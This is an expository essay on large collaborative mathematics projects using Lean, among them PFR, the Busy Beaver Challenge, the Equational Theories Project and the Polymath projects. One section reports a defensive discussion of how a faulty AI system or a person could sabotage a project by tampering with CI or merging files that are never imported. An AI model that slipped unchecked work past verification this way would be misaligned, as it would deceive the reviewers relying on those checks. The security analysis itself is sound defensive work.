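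While the project was still running, Tao (2023) wrote on Mathstodon that Lean and a blueprint together achieve a "decoupling". Contributors can prove a lemma without fully understanding the whole proof, mathematicians who do understand it can write the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts can improve the code without knowing the field. Two people from different backgrounds can also usefully discuss one small step, because its formal statement is so precise.

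Tao's own share of the code supports this, but the skills are not fully separate. He added after the project that its leader may need to know enough Lean to state lemmas, if not to prove them. Someone who translates a lemma from the blueprint into Lean needs to understand both the mathematics and Lean's conventions, or the formal statement may not mean what the text does. But one person can translate lemmas for many others, who then only have to prove them.

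Writing a blueprint is also a skill. Tao came to see the blueprint as a kind of programming language that humans compile, which takes some effort to learn but much less than Lean. Bolan and colleagues advise writers to spell out details that a paper would call obvious, to prefer many small lemmas to a few large ones, and to give explicit constants. A paper may say only that one quantity is at most a constant times another, which is easier for a human to read but harder to formalise. Floris van Doorn, who worked on PFR, was impressed that the blueprint had enough detail for an outsider to formalise a single lemma without knowing its context, though he added that this was true "at least for a Lean expert".

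### Two longer projects

The Prime Number Theorem And project started in 2024. It is named after the theorem that, for large x, the number of primes up to x is close to x divided by the natural logarithm of x. In September 2025, Bolan and colleagues listed the project with no end date.

Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem is far larger. Watkins reports that a British research council gave Buzzard a five-year grant for it in 2024. His first aim was to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. The method is the same as in the small example, with whole theories in place of Lemma C. Contributors can state the older results, derive Fermat's Last Theorem from them, and leave their proofs for later. The known proof draws on many areas of mathematics, including real analysis, which Buzzard is not especially fond of and can leave to others.

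More people were joining by August 2025, and a month later Bolan and colleagues still listed the project as unfinished. Anthropic has since formalised the whole theorem, so Buzzard's project is no longer needed for a formal proof. It could still be useful, because a proof that people have divided into lemmas they understand should be easier to build on than one nobody has read.

### The Busy Beaver Challenge

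The Busy Beaver Challenge could divide its work without a blueprint. It concerned Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols follows a table of at most ten instructions. BB(5) is the largest number of steps such a machine can take on a blank tape before it stops. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no machine beats this record, people had to show that every other machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. There are more than 16 trillion possible tables, but leaving out those that differ only in trivial ways reduces the number to 181,385,789.

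Each claim that a particular machine never stops can be proved independently of the others, so the Busy Beaver problem was already divided into separate lemmas. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up a website with a database of unsolved machines. Volunteers then wrote deciders, programs that each settle a large family of machines, in whatever programming language they liked. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of people joined the discussions. Most contributors had no academic affiliation, most had never met in person, and some were anonymous. Many newcomers found the project's chat server overwhelming, and a few people had to work as "research maintainers" to keep track of what the group knew.

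At first the group accepted a decider only if a second contributor had independently reproduced its results and someone had written an ordinary proof that the method was correct. Then, in the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys surprised the others with a complete proof in Coq (now Rocq). It incorporated almost all of the group's earlier work, including formal proofs by Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen for 12 of the 13 machines that no decider could settle. mxdys had also improved some deciders and invented others. The proof generates the full list of machines inside Coq, which the others had thought would take too much computation. This made the database and the old rules for accepting deciders obsolete.

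Nobody had to know who mxdys was to accept the result. The theorem and the definitions it uses are in a separate 121-line file, which people can read without knowing Coq. The proof uses a single axiom, that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. Coq experts also joined to review the proof and to rule out that it exploited a bug in Coq. Readers had much less reason to trust the value of BB(4) in 1983. Allen Brady, who found that value, had examined the last machines on long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would ever stop.

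The challenge shows that people can accept a major result from a contributor they know only by a pseudonym. It is weaker evidence that amateurs could divide up other large proofs in the same way, since few theorems consist of millions of separate questions that a newcomer can understand.

### Where the division fails

A badly stated lemma can waste the time of the people who use it or the people who prove it. Suppose whoever states Lemma C forgets the condition that n is not a multiple of 3. The lemma is then false, because 3² leaves no remainder. Lean will still accept a proof of Lemma D that uses it, and the node for Lemma D will turn light green. Contributors may not notice the mistake until someone tries to prove Lemma C. If the statement instead claims only that n² never leaves a remainder of 2, someone can prove it, but the work is wasted because the result is too weak for Lemma D.

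Similar mistakes occurred in the PFR project. Tao reported that some lemmas in the blueprint lacked standard conditions and some dependencies were wrong, though all were easy to fix. The paper itself contained only very minor typos, but its authors had already gone through it several times. A group that starts from a less carefully checked paper would probably have more trouble.

An unsuitable definition does more damage, because every proof about an object depends on its definition. Bolan and colleagues therefore advise groups to discuss the main definitions at length and agree on them early. They add that reorganising a formal project can be easier than reorganising an informal one, presumably because Lean identifies every proof that a change breaks. Someone still has to repair those proofs. In the discussion after PFR, Utensil Song, who had adapted the blueprint software for Lean 4, warned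 that in some areas of mathematics the definitions could be the greatest obstacle. A large project may also need changes to mathlib, which involve many more people.

Somebody also has to understand the whole proof well enough to divide it. Tao (2023) could write most of the PFR blueprint in advance because the proof was short and elementary, but he expected a larger project to need a significant group of people to write its blueprint. Massot thought the main cause of delay in projects was a vague understanding of the mathematics rather than technical trouble with Lean. In his view, a detailed blueprint speeds up the work because its author has had to understand each step.

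Massot also doubted that other projects could match the speed of PFR. He wrote that Scholze or Tao could announce a project and have 15 people working on it at once, while less famous projects took much longer. At least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online in the three weeks the group spent formalising one. AI systems that can produce long Lean proofs have since made the proving much faster. At the time, Commelin pointed out that it was unclear whether formalisers would get credit for such work when they applied for jobs. Massot wanted the people who write blueprints to be credited too, even when the original proof was somebody else's.

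## The Equational Theories Project

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to see whether strangers and computers could use Lean to do new research together, whereas most of the groups in the previous section were formalising existing proofs. The contributors set out to answer about 22 million questions in algebra, and anyone could submit an answer that Lean would accept. According to Bolan and colleagues, the organisers chose these questions because they suited crowdsourcing and computers but still interested researchers.

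### Laws and implications

The questions are about magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that turns any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation doesn't have to follow any other rule. The integers form one magma under addition and another under subtraction. An equational law is an equation built from variables and ◇. It holds in a magma if both sides are equal whatever elements replace the variables. The commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, holds for addition but not for subtraction, since 5 − 3 is not 3 − 5.

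The project covered the laws that use ◇ at most four times. There are 4,694 such laws, not counting trivial ones such as x ◇ y = x ◇ y and counting two laws as one if they differ only in variable names or in which side comes first. Each law has a number. The commutative law is E43, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, is E4512.

One law implies another if the second holds in every magma where the first holds. The 4,694 laws form 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, and for each pair the contributors wanted to know whether the first law implies the second. They called the full set of answers the implication graph.

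Proving that an implication is true requires an argument that works for every magma. Some of these arguments are short. For example, the law E999, x = y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x)), implies E86, x = y ◇ (z ◇ (y ◇ x)). The two laws differ only in that E86 has z where E999 has z ◇ w. In a magma where E999 holds, every element is a product, because the law sets x equal to a product. So z ◇ w can be any element, and a single letter can replace it.

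Other implications are much harder to prove. Logicians have shown that no program can always determine whether one law implies another if the laws may have any length, so nobody could promise at the start that the project would finish.

### A refutation with eleven numbers

To show that an implication is false, one magma is enough, as long as the first law holds in it and the second fails. Consider E1286, which is x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), and the idempotent law E3, which is x = x ◇ x. To refute the claim that E1286 implies E3, take the numbers from 0 to 10 and calculate modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder on division by 11. Define x ◇ y as x + 7y. Working outward from the innermost bracket of E1286 gives:

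1. x ◇ y = x + 7y
2. (x ◇ y) ◇ x = (x + 7y) + 7x = 8x + 7y
3. ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = (8x + 7y) + 7y = 8x + 14y, which is 8x + 3y modulo 11
4. y ◇ (8x + 3y) = y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y

Since 56 is 5 × 11 + 1 and 22 is 2 × 11, the last line equals x, so E1286 holds. But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so E3 fails.

The number 7 comes from a search. Bolan and colleagues consider operations of the form x ◇ y = ax + by and do the same calculation with letters. E1286 then holds if ba³ + ab² = 1 and a + a²b² + b² = 0, while E3 holds only if a + b = 1. Modulo 11, a = 1 and b = 7 satisfy the first two equations, because 7 + 49 = 56 leaves remainder 1 and 1 + 49 + 49 = 99 leaves remainder 0. E3 fails because a + b is 8. A program has to try at most 121 pairs of a and b to find this example.

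Trying every possible operation would have been infeasible here. The smallest magma with more than one element that satisfies E1286 has seven elements, and there are about 10⁴¹ ways to fill in a seven-by-seven table. The operation x ◇ y = 2x + 6y modulo 7 satisfies E1286, but it also satisfies E3 because 2 + 6 = 1 modulo 7, so it cannot show that E1286 does not imply E3.

For most pairs, however, trying every table worked. A program checked all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements in 165 hours of processor time. Together, 524 of these magmas refute 13,632,566 implications. Bolan and colleagues call this 96.3 per cent of the false implications, but their total of 13,855,357 makes it 98.4 per cent. The lower figure matches their count for magmas with three elements, so they may have used the wrong number.

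A few magmas can refute many implications because each is tested against every law. If 1,000 laws hold in a magma and the other 3,694 fail, the magma refutes 1,000 × 3,694 implications, or nearly 3.7 million.

### From thousands of theorems to 22 million answers

Lean would take far too long to compile 22 million separate theorems, so the contributors proved 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations in Lean and derived all the other answers using two rules.

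The first rule is that implication is transitive, so if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. This rule can also show that one law does not imply another. E2, the law x = y, holds only in magmas with a single element, where every other law holds too, so E2 implies every law. E1286 does not imply E2, because it would then also imply E3, which the magma with eleven numbers rules out.

The second rule is duality. Reversing every product, so that x ◇ y becomes y ◇ x, turns each law into its mirror image and preserves every implication. The mirror image of E1286 is E2301, and E3 is its own mirror image, so E2301 doesn't imply E3 either.

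The number of proved implications can be so small because most of the true ones hold for the same reason. There are 1,496 laws equivalent to E2. One is x = y ◇ z, which forces all elements to be equal because x can vary while y ◇ z stays fixed. Each of these laws implies all 4,694, which accounts for about 7 million of the 8,178,279 true implications (counting each law as implying itself).

Lean guarantees the 597,582 starting results, but the claim that they settle all 22 million pairs depends on the programs that apply the two rules, which are outside Lean. Vlad Tsyrklevich, who worked on many of the automated proofs, warned in October 2024 that a bug in these programs could leave the graph less complete than everyone believed. Joachim Breitner wanted a single Lean theorem stating that the whole graph was correct. Tsyrklevich suggested proving, for each law, which laws it implies and which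 it doesn't, and checking that the two lists together cover all 4,694. Bolan and colleagues say such a theorem is possible in principle, but in December 2025 they were still relying on the outside programs. Anyone who doubts a particular pair can check it with a script by Amir Livne Bar-on that looks for a chain of proved results connecting the two laws.

### From a message to a merged proof

The project had more than fifty contributors in many time zones, and they had no agreed proof to divide up. A blueprint could not list the tasks in advance, so the contributors used it mainly to record methods and to work out the details of hard cases. A typical contribution went through these stages:

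1. Somebody raised an idea on Zulip or GitHub, and an organiser turned it into a task.
2. A contributor claimed the task by leaving a comment under it. A script recorded the claim and made sure that nobody else could claim the task at the same time. Contributors who got stuck could give a task back.
3. The contributor wrote the Lean code and opened a pull request linked to the task.
4. CI built the project, replayed the proofs through the kernel with lean4checker and checked them again with Lean4Lean. Bolan and colleagues believe that no project had used Lean4Lean this way before.
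5. A maintainer reviewed the code and merged it, and a script marked the task as complete.

Tao had managed the claims by hand in the PFR project, and he began this one the same way. On the third day, Tao (2024) wrote in *Thoughts and impressions thread* that the manual list had become extraordinarily time-consuming and that he would recommend the automated version to other Lean projects. Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem later adopted it.

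Most of the proofs came from automated theorem provers (ATPs), programs that search for proofs or counterexamples without human guidance. The contributors used one called Vampire a great deal. It can print the steps of a proof it finds, and a script translated each step into Lean for the kernel to check, so nobody had to trust Vampire or the script. To prove that E999 implies E86, Vampire assumed that E86 failed for some particular elements, then combined E999 with itself to get E86, which contradicted the assumption.

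The maintainers also banned `native_decide`, a tactic that requires trusting Lean's compiler. They kept other extensions of Lean out of the main repository, so some contributors had to rewrite proofs they had found with such tools.

### How the graph filled up

The number of open questions fell very quickly. Tao and others posted these figures as the project went along:

| Date | Implications still open |
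|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | about 22 million |
| 1 October | about 3 million |
| 12 October | 761 |
| 14 October | 364 |
| 29 October | 20 |
| 22 November | none without an informal proof |
| 14 April 2025 | none without a Lean proof |

On the second day Nicholas Carlini announced that he had generated 19,000 short proofs, and less than two hours later he had 54,000. By 5 October the contributors had translated the results of a large Vampire run into Lean and settled 99.866 per cent of the graph.

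Nobody found another true implication after that, apart from some that hold only for finite magmas. Tao had hoped for a deep one that ordinary mathematics had missed. In mid-October he set up a poll on how the project would end, and Mario Carneiro bet that some questions would stay open, first estimating 80 and later 5. Both estimates were wrong. All the remaining implications were false, and people had to build magmas to refute them.

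Some contributors were not experts. Livne Bar-on read Tao's blog post a few hours after it appeared and wrote the program that listed the laws, a task he saw as a programming puzzle. He then deliberately released some barely working scripts, because he had learned in software jobs that a rough version encourages better-qualified people to write a good one.

### Counterexamples without end

Some implications fail only in infinite magmas, and nobody can write out an infinite table. The contributors' most productive method for the hard cases was to start with a few entries and keep adding more. They called it the greedy method. It shows, for example, that E73, which is x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), does not imply E4380, which is x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x:

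1. Start with 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 0 ◇ 2 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 3. E4380 already fails for x = 0, because the left side is 0 ◇ 1 = 2 and the right side is 1 ◇ 0 = 3.
2. Choose a missing entry a ◇ b and make its value a new element c.
3. If b equals d ◇ a for some d, then E73 requires a ◇ (a ◇ b) to be d. Since a ◇ b is c, add the entry a ◇ c = d.
4. Repeat this for the other missing entries, including those that involve new elements, in an order that reaches each of them eventually.

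The process never stops, but every entry gets a value after finitely many steps and keeps it. The completed table satisfies E73 but not E4380.

The difficult part is proving that the entries never clash. Suppose x ◇ y and z ◇ y both had the value w for two different elements x and z. E73 would then require y ◇ (y ◇ w) to be both x and z. The proof therefore needs a rule against this, and somebody has to check that steps 2 and 3 never break it. The proof also needs a rule that x ◇ y never equals y, to avoid some awkward special cases.

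Harder laws require more rules and many more cases. Bolan and colleagues found that people made many mistakes in these arguments because they overlooked special cases. ATPs and Lean often revealed gaps, and closing some required major changes to the rules. These were working mathematicians checking fairly elementary arguments, so their mistakes are good evidence that formal proof was worth the effort in this project.

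The hardest case was showing that E1729, which is x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply E817. No finite magma refutes this implication, nor does any magma whose operation has the form x ◇ y = ax + by. Contributors refuted it by building a magma in stages. They first decided how its squares, the elements of the form x ◇ x, combine with each other, then how squares combine with other elements, and finally how the other elements combine among themselves. Finding and formalising the proof took several months, and several people wrote parts of its 4,000 lines of Lean.

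The contributors also worked out which implications hold for finite magmas. At least 820 implications hold for all finite magmas but not for all magmas, because a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element can't send two elements to the same place, whereas on an infinite set it can. The contributors could not determine whether E677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies E255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, in every finite magma. The mirror image of this implication is open for the same reason. Bolan and colleagues suspect that the implication is false, but as of December 2025 they had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

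### What went wrong

Several times, contributors thought they had proved that open implication. They had given the ATP Prover9 a fact about finite magmas as an assumption, that two properties are equivalent: y ◇ x = z ◇ x always implies y = z, and w ◇ u = v can always be solved for w. Each property needs its own "for every", covering all the elements it mentions. If the user leaves these out, Prover9 puts a single "for every" in front of the whole formula. The formula then covers the case where y and z are the same element, which makes the first property trivially true, so the second must be true as well. The contributors had therefore given Prover9 the assumption that w ◇ u = v always has a solution, which they had not proved. Prover9's deductions were valid, but the assumption was wrong. This is the same kind of error as a misformalisation, and a Lean version would have exposed it because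 somebody would have had to prove the assumption.

The scripts used alongside Lean had bugs. On the seventh day, a reporting error briefly led the contributors to believe that they had proved or conjectured 99.958 per cent of the answers, when the real figure was about 95 per cent. In November, Tsyrklevich found a bug in his calculations for finite magmas and had to withdraw the claim that the true implications were complete. Bolan and colleagues note that the CI scripts are not formally verified either.

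The project also had too few maintainers. It began with three and soon had four, including Shreyas Srinivas, who was already poring over enormous pull requests on the third day. He later said that maintenance was a full-time job and that more maintainers might have reviewed the automated contributions better. Some early choices were difficult to undo. Contributors developed a theory of free magmas, which consist of all the expressions one can build from some variables, before they noticed that mathlib already had one, and by then switching was not worth the effort. They also put all the laws in one very large Lean file.

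Tao concluded in October 2024 that a volunteer project could hardly get bigger than the Equational Theories Project. Carneiro objected that mathlib was bigger and had relied on volunteers for years. He thought a project could keep growing as long as it recruited maintainers in proportion to contributors. Tao withdrew the claim, but Srinivas pointed out that mathlib had years to turn contributors into reviewers, while a project that lasts a few weeks has to start with good reviewers. Bolan and colleagues agree with Srinivas and advise others to have a team of maintainers in place before inviting the public.

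Srinivas also worried that quick workers took most of the tasks before slower ones had a chance. Tao hoped that harder tasks would suit people who prefer to take their time. This probably happened, since the last cases took months.

The contributors also disagreed about what to keep in the repository. Joe McCann, a software engineer, thought it should not contain thousands of computer-generated proof files, since anyone could rerun the scripts. Srinivas answered that a script might produce something different next time, whereas a proof that Lean had accepted would remain valid. Breitner thought a script with fixed software versions would be reliable enough, and called it a somewhat embarrassing omission that nobody had packaged the searches for outsiders to repeat. This omission matters less than it would in an experimental science, because outsiders who can't repeat a search can still check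 every proof it found.

### How someone could sabotage the project

On 5 October 2024 Tao asked the others to think of ways in which a faulty AI system or a mischievous person could compromise the project. CI already included a separate check for extra axioms. Srinivas (2024), in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming Project vulnerabil*, answered that, if Lean's kernel has no bugs, the build and the external checkers should be enough in theory. He saw several dangers in practice:

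- An attacker could exploit a security hole in GitHub.
- Somebody could set up CI incorrectly, or slip a harmful change to the CI scripts into a pull request.
- Reviewers could miss things in very large contributions. Some pull requests added more than 100,000 lines, and Srinivas said he could only be sure that such code was properly included and that it compiled.
- A maintainer could merge a file that the project's top-level file does not import. CI would then never check it.

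The last danger, a file that the project never imports, is the easiest to overlook. The file would sit in the repository among thousands of checked ones, but Lean wouldn't compile it, so the build would succeed whatever it contained. Daniel Weber proposed that CI should check that the project imports every file, as mathlib's CI does. Eric Wieser suggested changing the build settings so that Lean always compiles everything. Srinivas wasn't sure that this would catch similar problems deeper in the folders, and said he had mainly wanted to show how human error complicates matters.

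These attacks all concern whether the kernel checks a proof and whether the report of that check can be trusted. None involves getting a false proof past the kernel. Someone who downloads the repository and runs the checkers doesn't have to rely on the project's CI, but still needs to make sure that the build includes every file.

Srinivas also asked what the project should do with the work of a banned contributor, whose proofs would still be valid. Tao thought the project should remove the work if this was reasonably easy, but keep it and explain publicly why if too much else depended on it.

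### Why it worked

Two days after the project's launch, Tao was surprised by how fast it was progressing. He thought crowdsourcing works very well for projects with a huge number of independent, easily understood pieces that people can tackle in many different ways. Most of the early tasks required little knowledge of Lean or algebra. In the PFR project, by contrast, much of the work had to wait until somebody had built the basic theory of entropy.

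He also thought it helped that different kinds of work were ready at different times. People proved the first implications by hand while others were still writing scripts, and by the time the ATPs produced proofs in bulk, the scripts could handle them. Early on, the contributors also agreed how to number the laws and which symbol to use for the operation. Such choices hardly matter in a paper, but renumbering just eleven laws had already caused a lot of typos.

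Bolan and colleagues stress that a project of this size needs maintainers who understand at least part of the mathematics, can work with both Lean and the scripts, and are willing to spend most of their time on other people's work.

The conditions Tao described applied to nearly all of the 22 million questions, but not to the last few. Bolan and colleagues count perhaps two dozen refutations that each needed a delicate construction. These were still separate problems, and Lean still checked the answers, but a newcomer could not solve one in an evening. They took up most of the project's seven months. A similar project on a harder subject would probably resemble those months more than the first ten days.

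Judging by the discussions of the time, language models played only a small part in the first two months. Tao used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to type in the statements of theorems and to convert text between Lean and LaTeX. It worked well because the statements were so similar. He also asked a GPT model whether a banned contributor could withdraw work released under the project's licence. On 1 October he expected AI-assisted proofs to start arriving soon, but that week Vampire settled most of what was left. The project did not achieve one of its secondary aims, to provide benchmarks for ATPs and AI systems, because none of the contributors had the expertise to build them to the standard specialists expect.

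### The tools in a new project

In *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4*, Le Floch (2026), one of the project's contributors, uses the project's tools to study semigroups, which are magmas where the associative law holds. Brackets make no difference in a semigroup, so the 4,694 laws reduce to 653, and many of these are equivalent, which leaves 122. Le Floch also considers combinations of these laws. For example, xx = xy and xx = yx together are equivalent to the single law xx = yz, under which all products are equal. The 122 laws can be combined in 2¹²² ways, but he finds that only 456 of the combinations are not equivalent to one another.

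He kept the project's numbering and reused its tools for finite tables and its program for translating Vampire's proofs into Lean. Python scripts generated most of the 45 megabytes of Lean code. He used ChatGPT only to suggest Lean syntax and to clear up a confusion about lattices, the kind of ordering in the paper's title.

One of Le Floch's scripts had created equations in an invalid form and then produced false claims that certain laws were equivalent. He discovered the mistake only when he could not formalise the claims in Lean.

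Three parts of the result are not yet formalised:

- that the list of 653 laws is complete
- that every set of laws is equivalent to one of the 456 combinations
- that the 456 combinations are all different from one another

The second gap is small. Le Floch has proved in Lean that adding any one of the 122 laws to any of the 456 combinations gives another of the 456, so a reader can reach every set by adding one law at a time. The third gap matters more. The finite tables that distinguish the combinations are in Lean, as are lists of the laws that hold or fail in each table, but Le Floch has not yet used them to prove the combinations different, so Lean's theorems would still be true if two of the combinations were the same. Together with the short argument for the second gap, these theorems show that the listed laws give at most 456 combinations. The claim that there are no fewer depends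 on his scripts and on the ATPs they call.

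## Expert reading in the Polymath projects, compared with formal checking

Strangers were doing research together online, without a proof assistant, fifteen years before the Equational Theories Project. In a Polymath project, anyone could post an idea on a public blog, and other mathematicians read it and decided whether it was right. Some of these projects worked very well, so they are a good test of what expert reading can do and what Lean adds.

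### Research in blog comments

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed the idea in January 2009. In an essay that Michael Nielsen discusses in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers asked about problems that do not naturally split into a vast number of subtasks. He hoped that many mathematicians could solve such a problem if each contributed small thoughts to a public discussion. The organisers of the Equational Theories Project instead picked a question that came in millions of separate pieces.

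*But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* (Barany, 2010), a sociological study of the first Polymath project, describes how the discussion worked. Gowers wanted short comments with one thought each. He asked participants not to go away and calculate on paper, so that everyone could see how the others were thinking, but they did not follow this strictly. They numbered their comments for later reference and collected background material on a wiki. The blogging software was not made for mathematics, and most participants could not edit their posted comments, so mistyped formulas stayed on the page.

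Readers replied when they noticed a mistake, but nobody was assigned to check proofs. A few experts kept track of what was worth pursuing. This was a lot of work because more than twenty comments arrived each day, many of them longer than Gowers had intended. Barany found that frequent assessments by Gowers and Terence Tao strongly shaped what the others worked on. An idea could also fail because its author couldn't explain it well enough in a comment.

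### Polymath1: a new proof of a known theorem

The first project, Polymath1, was about the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* describes in terms of a high-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe. On the ordinary board, a player can occupy six of the nine squares without completing a row, a column or the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is the only diagonal the theorem counts. Adding dimensions turns the board into a cube of 27 cells, then a four-dimensional board of 81, and so on. The theorem is that, as the number of dimensions grows, the largest share of cells a player can occupy without completing a line approaches zero. It also holds for boards with longer sides.

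Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved this with ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted a proof that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, and he declared success in under six weeks. By then the group had a convincing outline, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' accounts. Writing it up took closer to six months, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2012.

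Nielsen counted 23 people who made notable contributions in the first seven weeks, though he warned that his source, the project's own timeline, was a rough guide. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something highly influential. They also concluded that leadership was important to the project's success. Not all participants in the Polymath projects were professional mathematicians. Inverse's *Dream Teams* quotes Jason Dyer, a mathematics teacher in Arizona, who had assumed that no unsolved problem was within his reach until he worked on some of the Polymath problems.

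### Polymath8: gaps between primes

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, and nobody had previously proved such a result for any fixed bound. Tao recalls in the Polymath retrospective that he was sceptical when he heard rumours of the proof, because many claimed proofs about twin primes had failed and Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. Tao took it seriously once a friend he trusted told him that the *Annals* had refereed and accepted the paper. His doubts were reasonable, but he had not yet seen the proof, so they were not based on its contents.

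Other mathematicians soon began to lower the number, and in June they organised their efforts as the eighth Polymath project. The number comes from patterns such as (0, 2, 6), which stands for n, n + 2 and n + 6. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is of little use for finding primes, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. A pattern is admissible if there is no prime that always divides at least one of its numbers. Zhang showed that for any admissible pattern of k = 3,500,000 numbers, there are infinitely many n for which at least two of the numbers are prime. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern, so people could improve the bound by finding a narrower admissible pattern or by proving Zhang's result for a smaller k.

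| Stage | k | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's paper | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Narrower patterns | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| First numerical improvements to k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| A better choice of function in Zhang's argument | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

The participants split into five groups. Three improved different parts of Zhang's estimates of how primes are distributed, a fourth turned each improvement into a smaller k, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. For several weeks the bound fell almost daily. The problem had turned out to divide rather well, whereas Gowers had originally asked about problems that don't.

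While the participants were proofreading their paper in October 2013, James Maynard, who had not taken part, announced a simpler argument that gave a bound of 600. He joined them for a second phase, and by May 2014 they had lowered the bound to 246.

### Who caught the mistakes

Tao wrote long explanatory posts on each part of Zhang's proof, and readers quickly pointed out typos and small errors in them. When the number theorist János Pintz released a paper with better constants, participants checked it within a day or two and corrected some of the arithmetic. Gergely Harcos, who likes to check every line, thought of himself as an early referee for the project. He also posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Tao wrote short programs to verify numbers produced by other people's programs.

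Pace Nielsen, who also later worked on the Equational Theories Project, found a different kind of mistake. He realised that a construction the group was attempting would contradict the parity barrier, a known limit on what methods like Zhang's can prove. He could tell that the attempt would fail without looking for the faulty step. Lean's kernel could only have rejected a particular proof, and the group did not have one yet.

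The paper on the first phase was 163 pages long. Emmanuel Kowalski of ETH Zurich, one of its authors, checked it line by line and recalculated every numerical constant without copying anything from the text. He found one rather minor mathematical mistake, and none of the numbers had to change. The journal's referees, whose reports he called extremely thorough, then found a few more similar slips.

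This is an impressive record for a paper of that length by a large group of authors. But one very careful reader was not enough, since the referees found slips that Kowalski had missed. Kowalski thought the number of problems was exceptionally small and gave much of the credit to Tao's guidance. He expected that a similar paper might contain serious errors if its authors worked more independently and did not fully understand one another's sections. Wouter Castryck, who had searched for narrow patterns, admitted that he did not understand every detail of the paper, which he found somewhat uncomfortable as a co-author.

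Kowalski's worry is a strong argument for formal proof in large collaborations, since Lean would have checked that the five groups' results fitted together.

### An error that lasted twenty years

*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes a mistake that ordinary reading had missed. In 2006 four physicists published a paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, an extension of the standard theory of particle physics with two Higgs fields of the usual kind instead of one. A formula called the potential gives the energy of these fields. The model makes sense only if the potential is stable, meaning that it never goes below some fixed number. The 2006 paper's main theorem is a test for stability, and physicists have used the paper as a standard reference.

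Tooby-Smith, a researcher at the University of Bath, wanted to add the theorem to Physlib, a library of physics in Lean. He chose this paper because he thought it would be easy to formalise and was probably correct. He had seen nothing in the literature to suggest a problem with it.

After a change of variables, the potential has the form

V = r · a(k) + r² · b(k).

Here r is a positive number that measures the size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they are related. The functions a and b depend on the details of the model. The 2006 paper claims that V is stable exactly when, for every k, either b(k) is positive, or b(k) is zero and a(k) is not negative.

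It is easy to see why people believed this. If one fixes k and varies r, the condition guarantees that V has a lowest value. When b(k) is positive and a(k) is negative, that value is −a(k)²/4b(k). But V is stable only if a single number lies below the lowest values for all k, and the condition does not guarantee that. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, a(k) = k₂ and b(k) = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are the first two components of k. The potential passes the test, because b(k) is positive unless k₁ is 1, and in that case k₂ has to be 0 (or k would be too long), so a(k) is 0 as well. Now let k₁ approach 1:

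| k₁ | k₂ | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.25 |
| 0.98 | about −0.2 | about −25 |
| 0.9998 | about −0.02 | about −2,500 |

The values fall without limit, so the potential is unstable. Each k has a lower bound, but no single bound works for all k. The mistake is in the order of quantifiers, like the one in the formal statement of Erdős problem 944.

The error probably did little harm. Many physicists consider only the part of the potential that gives b, and the test fails only for potentials on the border between stable and unstable. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected test in Lean. As far as he knows, this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper by formalising it. He finds it worrying that it turned up in one of the first papers anyone tried to formalise. We can't tell from one case how common such errors are, but he had not picked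 the paper because he suspected it, so finding one this early would be surprising if they were very rare.

Experts could have found the error, since a physicist can follow the counterexample in a few minutes, but they had no reason to examine a step that looked right. Someone who writes the proof in Lean has to justify that step even if it looks right.

The final conclusion still needed expert reading. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the condition on a and b does not guarantee stability. The theorem as printed in 2006 is a reworked version of that condition, and he left readers to check the connection between the two in the original paper.

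### How many people, and how much reading

Polymath and Lean projects have attracted groups of roughly similar size. Polymath1 had 23 notable contributors, and Polymath8 had perhaps one or two dozen active participants. The PFR project had about thirty contributors, and the Equational Theories Project had more than fifty. The counting methods differ, so the figures are only weak evidence that Lean brings in larger groups.

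The two approaches differ much more in how many contributions a group can accept. Bolan and colleagues point out that in the Polymath model human moderators had to review every contribution and fit it in with the rest, which was not feasible for over twenty million statements. It was already hard work with a few dozen comments a day. Tao says the first phase of Polymath8 took several months of his time, and he had mixed feelings about starting a second. Projects that use Lean also run short of maintainers, but their maintainers do not have to find the errors in each proof.

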